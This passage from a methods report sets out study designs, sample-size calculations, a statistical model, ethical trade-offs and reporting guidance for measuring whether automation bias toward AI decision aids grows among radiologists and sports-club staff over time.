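Researchers can also compare radiologists on the same shift, who should see similar patients if each new scan goes to whichever radiologist is free. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to combine this almost random assignment with the staggered rollout to estimate how the software affects radiologists' skill and how they balance missed clots against false alarms. They collected 60 patient characteristics to test whether the assignment was close to random.

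A study of whether automation bias grows could compare a radiologist who had used the software for three years with one who had used it for three months. If they worked the same shift, they would see similar patients and use the same version of the software. But their length of use would not be randomly assigned. The more experienced user is probably older and may have learned to read scans before the software existed.

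An average can also hide large differences among reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed better at picking out the useful parts of the additional information they had. If reviewers in a hospital differ as much, *B* could grow sharply for some and not at all for others.

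### Periods without the aid

A department can switch the aid off for planned periods to see how well people work alone. If it chooses the periods at random and keeps the software running without showing its output, it can estimate *B*, *R* and any loss of skill. Existing examples fall short of this. Baseball's minor leagues switched the automated calls on and off by day of the week, so any difference between midweek and weekend games would affect the comparison. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 100 ultrasound studies unaided and then another 100 with AI, looking for a severely narrowed heart valve. Everyone worked unaided first, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from that of practice.

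The length of each period affects what it measures. As with the umpires' earpiece, a single day without an aid may mainly show a lapse in attention, while three months may give people time to recover. A study could compare the first days of each period with the later ones to see how quickly performance returns.

Staff who know the dates may also postpone difficult cases until the aid is back, which would make unaided work look better than it is. Clinics can often do this by moving an appointment, but a team doctor can rarely postpone a decision about Saturday's match.

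### Updates, faults and outages

Sometimes a software fault creates wrong advice that researchers could not ethically have created. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. A fault then made the software treat some of the information in those records as missing, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

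De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that workers had often made up for the fault. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The software also marked the riskiest reports for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. They investigated 66% of all marked reports, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

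The workers could still see the records behind the score and had learned the job without it, advantages that other reviewers may lack. The study also does not provide a value for *B*(*t*), because nobody knows what the workers would have decided with no score. It counted a score as an "error" if it differed from the one the software should have shown, but that intended score could itself have been wrong about the child. The same kind of data could still reveal growth in automation bias if researchers compared how often workers overcame the fault soon after the launch and a year later.

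A software update can help test whether people's trust in an aid is justified. Suppose a new version makes more mistakes on one kind of scan. Radiologists who still check its output should reject more of its advice on those scans, while those who have stopped checking will not. The hospital could keep running the old version, without showing radiologists its output, to find scans where the two versions disagree. The new mistakes may be harder to spot than the old ones, so a blinded panel should judge how difficult the scans are.

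An outage removes the aid without warning, so staff cannot postpone difficult cases. But it may also disrupt other systems. If the clot software fails, radiologists lose its ordering of the queue as well as its alerts, and a wider network failure could slow all their work.

### Problems that affect every design

A study can miss growing automation bias if the aid influences the reference standard. Suppose clot software misses 20 clots and radiologists catch eight of them. If researchers treat the signed report as the right answer, the other 12 clots are missing from the data and the radiologists seem to have made no omission errors. If they become less careful and catch only four, they still seem to have made none. Later tests may not solve this, because patients whose scans the software flagged are likely to get more tests.

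Checking only the cases in which the person and the aid disagreed misses the errors they share. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed as first reader. Independent experts therefore have to review a random sample that includes cases of agreement, without knowing whether the person saw any advice. The adjudicators in the simulated consultations were blinded in this way. Tennis avoids the problem because its cameras work independently of the officials.

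Staff turnover can make automation bias appear to grow. Suppose half of a department's radiologists accept 20% of the wrong advice they see and the other half accept 60%, for an average of 40%. If the more sceptical half leaves, the average rises to 60% even though no individual radiologist accepts more wrong advice than before. Researchers should follow the same people over time and report separately on those who join. Even then, the people who stay may be the ones who like the aid most.

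People may also take more care because they know they are in a study. If that effect wears off, errors will rise over time and look like growing automation bias. Comparing *B* early and late removes any change in general care that affects shown and withheld cases equally, but it does not help if being studied made people check the aid's advice more carefully. Withholding advice or planting cases as a permanent routine would make the study feel less unusual.

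### The ethics of hiding advice and planting errors

Hiding an aid's advice is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the aid helps, because patients treated without the advice get the same care that everyone got before. A hospital that gives a new aid to every patient is also experimenting on them, but without a comparison group that could reveal harm. Dane County's trial caused no measurable harm in either group.

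Withholding the software's marks becomes harder to justify as evidence of their benefit accumulates. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers, so a programme would need a very good reason to hide the marks. Patients could also object that the hospital concealed information about them for the benefit of future patients.

Even running an aid silently before its launch raises this question, because the aid may flag a cancer that the radiologist missed. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation, radiologists and clinicians could not see the software's output, and researchers reviewed it only afterwards. Hiding the output was also a safety measure, because it kept untested software from misleading anyone. That reason no longer applies once a hospital has used an aid successfully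 for years.

One compromise is to delay the advice until the software has recorded the reviewer's own decision, then show it before anyone acts on that decision. A short delay does little harm for most scans, but even minutes can matter with a suspected clot, so the hospital could keep moving flagged scans to the top of the queue. Their position would hint at what the software had found, though. Reviewers might also take less care with the first decision if they knew that help was coming.

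Deliberately giving wrong advice about a real patient is much harder to justify. If the safeguard fails, an error that researchers planted can harm the patient. Even if it works, planted errors deceive staff, take time away from patients and may make staff reject good advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it ethically unfeasible to run a randomised trial of wrong scores in child welfare.

One argument for planting wrong advice is that aids already give it to clinicians, often at a rate nobody measures. If reviewers are gradually getting worse at catching it and nobody finds out, patients are harmed. Airports accept some deception of their staff for a similar reason. Planting old cases answers most of the objections, because no current patient depends on the decision. Staff can agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, and Evans and colleagues obtained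 written consent from all 14 radiologists. Since hospitals can test staff this way, they have little justification for planting wrong advice about current patients.

How a hospital uses the results can also affect how radiologists behave. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners with low detection rates for retraining. Radiologists who feared the same might start looking for signs that a case was planted, which would distort the measurement and could distract them from real patients. A hospital testing for growing bias could promise to report only group results.

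In sport, the main risk of hiding a score from staff is that a player gets injured when a warning could have led staff to act. Players should therefore have to consent, but they may find it hard to refuse a club that employs them and picks the team. A players' union or a league would be better placed than the club to ask for their consent.

### Which designs rule out which explanations

The table shows whether each design can distinguish an increase in the harm caused by wrong advice from four rival explanations. In every design, researchers also need to follow the same reviewers over time to rule out turnover.

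| Design | Justified trust in a good aid | Deskilling | Different patients or players | A changed aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding advice at random | Yes, if the study also measures the benefit of right advice | Yes, especially with a group that never uses the aid | Mostly, since the change affects shown and withheld cases | Only if researchers record the version and its errors |
| Recording a first judgement | Partly, since the request changes behaviour | Partly, since first judgements may become hasty | Partly | Only if researchers record the version and its errors |
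| Planting old cases | Yes, if some carry right advice | Yes, if some carry no advice | Yes, if chance decides when each case appears | Yes, if the planted advice stays the same |
| Staggered introduction | Not alone | Not alone | Yes for changes common to all sites, while some are still waiting | Partly, by comparing sites that use the same version |
| Near-random allocation to reviewers | Not alone | Not alone | Yes, within the same shift | Yes, within the same shift |
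| Planned periods without the aid | Yes, if the aid runs silently | Yes, but a lapse in attention can look the same | Yes, if chance decides the periods and staff cannot move cases | Only if researchers record the version and its errors |
| Updates and faults | Partly, since justified trust should fall when the aid gets worse | No | Partly, over short periods | The change itself is the test |
| Outages | Partly, if a record of what the aid would have advised exists | Partly, since other systems may fail too | Partly, over short periods | Yes, if the version stays the same |

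## A worked study plan for a hospital and for sports clubs

In a two-year study, a group of hospitals could test whether automation bias grows by withholding advice at random. Sports clubs could run a weaker version in one season.

### A two-year hospital study

Suppose six hospitals are about to introduce software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. They recruit 60 radiologists who have never used it. Each hospital contributes 1,900 non-urgent X-rays a month, so each radiologist reads about 190. The software processes every X-ray, but for one in five, chosen at random, it hides the result and displays only a notice saying so. The radiologist reads the X-ray and signs the report as usual.

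Researchers compare error rates in months 1 to 6 with those in months 19 to 24. The software keeps hiding one result in five during the year in between so that the later period does not feel like a new test.

To protect patients, a duty radiologist outside the study follows up within a day on any mark that a signed report does not mention. The check applies whether or not the software hid the result, so the radiologists have no reason to take less care with one group of X-rays. Only the first signed report counts as the radiologist's decision. Knowing about the check could make radiologists more willing to report doubtful shadows, much as review seems to have changed tennis officials' calls. This should affect both groups about equally.

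Two outside experts re-read a sample of X-rays to set the reference standard, and a third settles their disagreements. They do not see the software's output, the signed report or the date. In each window, they re-read all 13,680 X-rays that radiologists read with the software's results hidden, and a random quarter of the 80% read with its help, which is also 13,680. They also re-read some early X-rays mixed in with the late ones, to check whether their own standards have shifted.

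An error is a signed report that disagrees with the experts about whether the X-ray shows something that needs follow-up. Advice is wrong if the software disagrees with the experts about this. The primary outcome is the growth in harm from wrong advice, *B*(late) − *B*(early). Secondary outcomes are the benefit of right advice (*R*), the error rate when radiologists can't see the software's result, and how much radiologists check, measured by reading time and by whether they open the patient's earlier images.

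### How many X-rays the study needs

Assume that radiologists make these errors on X-rays for which the software's advice is wrong:

| | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 15% | 15% |
| Advice shown | 25% | 35% |

The harm from wrong advice then doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For four cells of equal size, the number of cases in each is

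*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells) ÷ growth²

where *p* is a cell's error rate. Here that is 7.85 × 0.67 ÷ 0.10², or 526.

This assumes that every case is independent, but cases read by the same radiologist resemble each other. Multiplying by a design effect of 1.3 corrects for this and gives 684 cases per cell, or 2,736 in all. If the software is wrong on 5% of X-rays, the experts must re-read about 55,000 to find that many errors. If both experts spend a minute on each X-ray, they will need about 1,800 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one person.

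The error rates are guesses, and radiologists may be much easier to mislead, as they seemed to be in the BI-RADS experiment. But the sample size depends much more on the size of the growth and the software's own error rate than on these guesses. If all four rates were close to 50%, where yes-or-no results vary most, each cell would need 785 cases before adjusting for the design effect.

| Change to the plan | Wrong-advice cases | X-rays to re-read |
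|---|---|---|
| None | 2,736 | 55,000 |
| Software wrong on 10% of X-rays | 2,736 | 27,000 |
| Software wrong on 2% | 2,736 | 137,000 |
| Software wrong on 1% | 2,736 | 274,000 |
| Harm grows by 5 points, with the same design effect | 10,656 | 213,000 |
| 30 radiologists | 3,916 | 78,000 |
| 120 radiologists | 2,380 | 48,000 |
| Half of the wrong-advice cases planted | 2,736 | 27,000 |

The rows for 30 and 120 radiologists are based on the variation between radiologists that the design effect represents. With 60 radiologists, a design effect of 1.3 is right if the growth in harm has a standard deviation of about 13.3 points across radiologists. With the same variation but only 13 radiologists, no number of X-rays would be enough, because more X-rays could not show whether those 13 were typical. Adding hospitals spreads the work, and it also reduces the total number of X-rays needed if the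 new hospitals bring more radiologists.

A rarer kind of scan would be harder to study. The eight sites in the lung-clot study together did 1,200 to 1,600 clot scans a month from late 2020 to 2022, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. At that rate, the sites would have needed about three years to supply 55,000 scans, even if experts re-read every scan.

If researchers plant old X-rays on which the software is known to be wrong, they already have the answers and can skip the re-reading. To supply all 2,736 cases, each radiologist would read about 46 planted X-rays, or roughly four a month during the two windows. Half of them would show the wrong advice. A radiologist who already sees seven or eight pieces of wrong advice a month would then see nine or ten, which is probably too small an increase to arouse suspicion. But the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the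 software's current ones, so planting only half of the cases would be safer.

Researchers should show each planted X-ray in both windows, to different radiologists. They can also concentrate the early showings in the first few weeks, because a six-month early window could miss fast growth. If harm rose steadily from 10 to 20 points over the first six months and then levelled off, the early window would average 15 points, and the study would measure growth of only 5 points instead of 10.

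### The statistical model

A mixed-effects model estimates average effects while allowing radiologists and X-rays to differ from one another. Let *S* be 1 if the software shows its advice, *L* be 1 in the late window and *W* be 1 if the advice is wrong, with each being 0 otherwise. The model is

P(error) = *a* + *bS* + *cL* + *dSL* + *W*(*e* + *fS* + *gL* + *hSL*) + radiologist effect + case effect

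When the advice is right, showing it changes the error rate by *b* in the early window and by *b* + *d* in the late window, so the benefit has grown by −*d*. When the advice is wrong, showing it changes the error rate by *b* + *f* early and by *b* + *f* + *d* + *h* late, so the harm has grown by *d* + *h*, which is the primary outcome.

The term *h*, which combines whether the advice is wrong, whether it is shown, and time, equals the growth in harm plus the growth in benefit. If radiologists came to benefit 10 points more from right advice but were no easier to mislead, *h* would be 10 points, and researchers who tested only *h* would wrongly report growing bias.

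The required sample size also depends on the scale used to measure growth. Researchers often analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the assumed figures would require 868 cases per cell instead of 526, before adjusting for the design effect, and a study with 526 would have only about a 59% chance of detecting the growth. The plan therefore tests the difference in percentage points, which also determines the number of extra errors.

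The radiologist effect has to let radiologists differ both in accuracy and in how fast their harm from wrong advice grows. Otherwise the model would understate the uncertainty in the average growth rate. Researchers can estimate the case effect only from planted X-rays that several radiologists read. Each of the other X-rays is read by just one radiologist, so researchers can't tell whether a mistake came from a difficult X-ray or bad luck.

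### Stopping rules, updates and registration

An independent committee compares serious missed findings after months 6, 12 and 18. If they are more common when the software hides its result, with a p-value below 0.001, the software stops hiding results and the study continues with planted X-rays only. If they are more common when the software shows its result, the hospitals switch it off. The strict threshold guards against false alarms from repeated comparisons. The committee does not test for growth in harm before the end of the study, because half of the evidence comes from the late window.

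The software may also get worse. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting limits in advance for pausing a model or returning to an earlier version. In its example, a hospital disables a sepsis model's alerts for patients aged 70 and over after its predictions drift, then runs the corrected version silently for seven days before using it again. A pause in the X-ray study would give radiologists extra practice without the software, so researchers would have to record its dates.

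This study is meant to measure whether people change, which is easier to see if the AI version stays the same for two years. Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit clinical AI poorly because a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. That is a real drawback when the aim is to learn whether a product works, but it matters less here. If the hospitals have to install an update, the old version can keep running in the background without showing its advice to staff. Researchers can then repeat the analysis on X-rays for which both versions give the same advice.

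Before the first X-ray, the researchers publish the protocol, including the definition of an error, the two windows, the primary outcome, the rules for interpreting the results and how they will handle radiologists who leave. The main analysis covers only people who work in both windows, so the hospitals should recruit perhaps 70 radiologists to finish with 60. SPIRIT 2025, the current standard for trial protocols, has a 34-item checklist, according to the University of Oxford.

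### A season in sports clubs

For the sports study, suppose 20 clubs with 25 players each use the same injury-risk tool for a 40-week season, which gives 20,000 player-weeks. At each club, three staff decide on training, for example a doctor, a physiotherapist and a fitness coach. The tool must recommend an action, such as a lighter session. Chen's survey of Chinese athletes used the same criterion and did not count devices that only display raw data.

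Every Monday, the responsible staff member records whether each player should train fully, train lightly or rest. The tool then shows its score for the player, but in one in five player-weeks, chosen at random, it instead shows a notice that a lottery has hidden the score. The staff member then makes a final decision. The tool always shows scores above a limit set in advance, and the analysis excludes those player-weeks.

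The cases where the score is hidden show how often staff would have changed their decisions anyway. Suppose staff plan full training for players whom the tool would rest. If they change their minds in 12% of those cases when they see the score and in 3% when they do not, seeing the score accounts for 9 percentage points. If that difference rose to 18 points by the end of the season, it would show that deference had grown. Staff will sometimes remember last week's score when this week's is hidden, so the true effect may be larger.

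We cannot tell from these decisions whether deference caused more mistakes, because nobody can observe a player's true risk of injury. Counting injuries would not help much. At 20 injuries per 1,000 player-weeks, the season would produce about 400 injuries, and the study could reliably detect an effect of the score only if using the score prevented about a third of them.

Test cases partly fill this gap. Every quarter, each staff member assesses six anonymised players from other clubs. In two cases, the researchers alter the data that the tool reads. For example, they might delete a recent hamstring injury, so that the score falls from 30% to 10%, while the staff member's copy of the records still shows the injury. The original 30% may not be accurate, but the 10% is based on false data, and someone who reads the records should be able to tell. In two more cases, the researchers alter the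 data in the same way but the tool hides the score. In the last two, the staff member sees a score based on the correct data. A panel of sports doctors, who see the full records but no score, decides what a sound decision would be in each case.

With 60 staff, this gives 120 cases per quarter with a misleading score and 120 with a hidden one. Under the hospital study's assumptions, comparing the first and last quarters would have about a 22% chance of detecting a 10-point increase in harm. The increase would need to be about 24 points for an 80% chance of detection. Matching the hospital study would take 114 clubs, or more than 30 test cases per person each quarter, which staff would probably rush.

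The club study therefore measures less than the hospital study. Its everyday decisions can show that staff defer to the tool, but not whether those decisions are wrong. Its test cases show only whether staff depart from expert judgement, not whether players get hurt. Staff also know when they are being tested, and recording a decision first may prevent some omission errors. One season may also be too short for habits to change much.

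### Reporting guidance

CONSORT 2025, the general standard for reporting randomised trials, has 30 items and replaced the 2010 version, according to a summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). For trials of AI, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 checklist (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of AI decision aids that influence real care (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

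Neither CONSORT-AI nor DECIDE-AI appears to have a successor yet. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* includes no revision of CONSORT-AI, and its *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* includes no new version of DECIDE-AI. These lists are weak evidence because they are not kept up to date; the first still describes the CONSORT update as planned for 2022. However, Fosset and colleagues treated both AI guidelines as current in August 2026.

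The hospital study is a large randomised trial, so CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT-AI apply. The club study is also randomised, but it is small and early, so DECIDE-AI applies as well. Vasey and colleagues count healthy people as patients when a tool informs a preventive decision about them, which includes a footballer with an injury-risk score.

| What the guidance asks for | How the plans meet it |
|---|---|
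| The aid's version and any changes (CONSORT-AI) | One version throughout, with the old one running silently after any update |
| How its output entered decisions, and any departure from the protocol (CONSORT-AI) | A log of what each screen showed and what the reviewer then decided |
| An analysis of the aid's errors (CONSORT-AI) | Expert re-reading in hospitals; altered test cases in clubs |
| How researchers handled poor or missing input data (CONSORT-AI) | Missing so far |
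| Why the trial ended, and what participants actually received (CONSORT 2025) | The committee's rules and the screen log |
| How researchers recruited and trained users, and how much they used the aid (DECIDE-AI) | Recruitment and use are covered; training is missing so far |
| Users' learning curves (DECIDE-AI) | Month-by-month estimates in hospitals; quarterly test cases in clubs |

The CONSORT 2025 items come from *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and the DECIDE-AI items come from the checklist reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). The plan has two gaps. Before the lottery, the hospitals should exclude X-rays that the software cannot process and report how many there were, and clubs need a similar rule for players whose trackers fail. Both studies should also give everyone the same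 training and describe it, since a warning about automation bias could change the result.

A trial could follow the guidelines and still not measure whether bias grows. DECIDE-AI includes an item on how often users agree with the aid, but the agreement rate cannot distinguish justified trust from automation bias. Vasey and colleagues discussed an item on how users' trust changes over time but left it out because there was no accepted way to measure trust. The plans avoid that problem by measuring decisions instead of trust.

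Trial reports often omit basic details. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports, almost all on language models. Only 23% fully reported the model's version, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of errors. An item counted as fully reported only if the report satisfied every part of it. If the hospitals' software used a language model to draft reports, Ko and colleagues would want the study's report to give the model's instructions, settings, dates of use and means of access as well as its version. Among the 19 glaucoma studies that Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues reviewed, the average report covered 30.3% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items, although about half of the studies were published before the guideline.

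### Reading the results

With the planned sample, the 95% confidence interval for the growth in harm would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out growth of 10 points but not growth of 5. "No change" in the table below means only that any change was too small for the study to detect.

The study could also show that bias had grown without settling whether radiologists' extra trust was worthwhile overall. If the software is wrong on 5% of X-rays, a rise of 10 percentage points in the harm from wrong advice adds five errors per 1,000 X-rays. Right advice is 19 times as common, so a rise of about half a point in its benefit would offset those errors. If radiologists make errors on about 5% of X-rays when the advice is right, the study could reliably detect a change in benefit of about one point at best, so it could miss the half-point rise.

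The hospitals could switch the software off for four weeks after month 24 to help distinguish lost skill from a lapse in attention. In the clubs, the same rules apply to the test cases, but everyday decisions can show only whether staff come to defer to the software more or less.

| Harm from wrong advice | Benefit of right advice | Errors with advice hidden | Checking with advice shown | Conclusion |
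|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Does not rise | No change | Falls | Growing automation bias, with nothing gained |
| Rises | Rises | No change | Falls | Growing automation bias, though total errors may have fallen |
| Rises | Rises | No change | No change | Learning to trust the aid, which is justified if total errors fall |
| Falls or does not change | Rises | No change | Shifts to cases where the aid is weak | Learning where the aid fails |
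| Any | Often rises | Rise, including on planted cases | Any | Deskilling, possibly alongside growing bias |
| Falls | Falls | No change | No change or rises | Declining use |
| No change | No change | No change | No change | No change large enough to detect |
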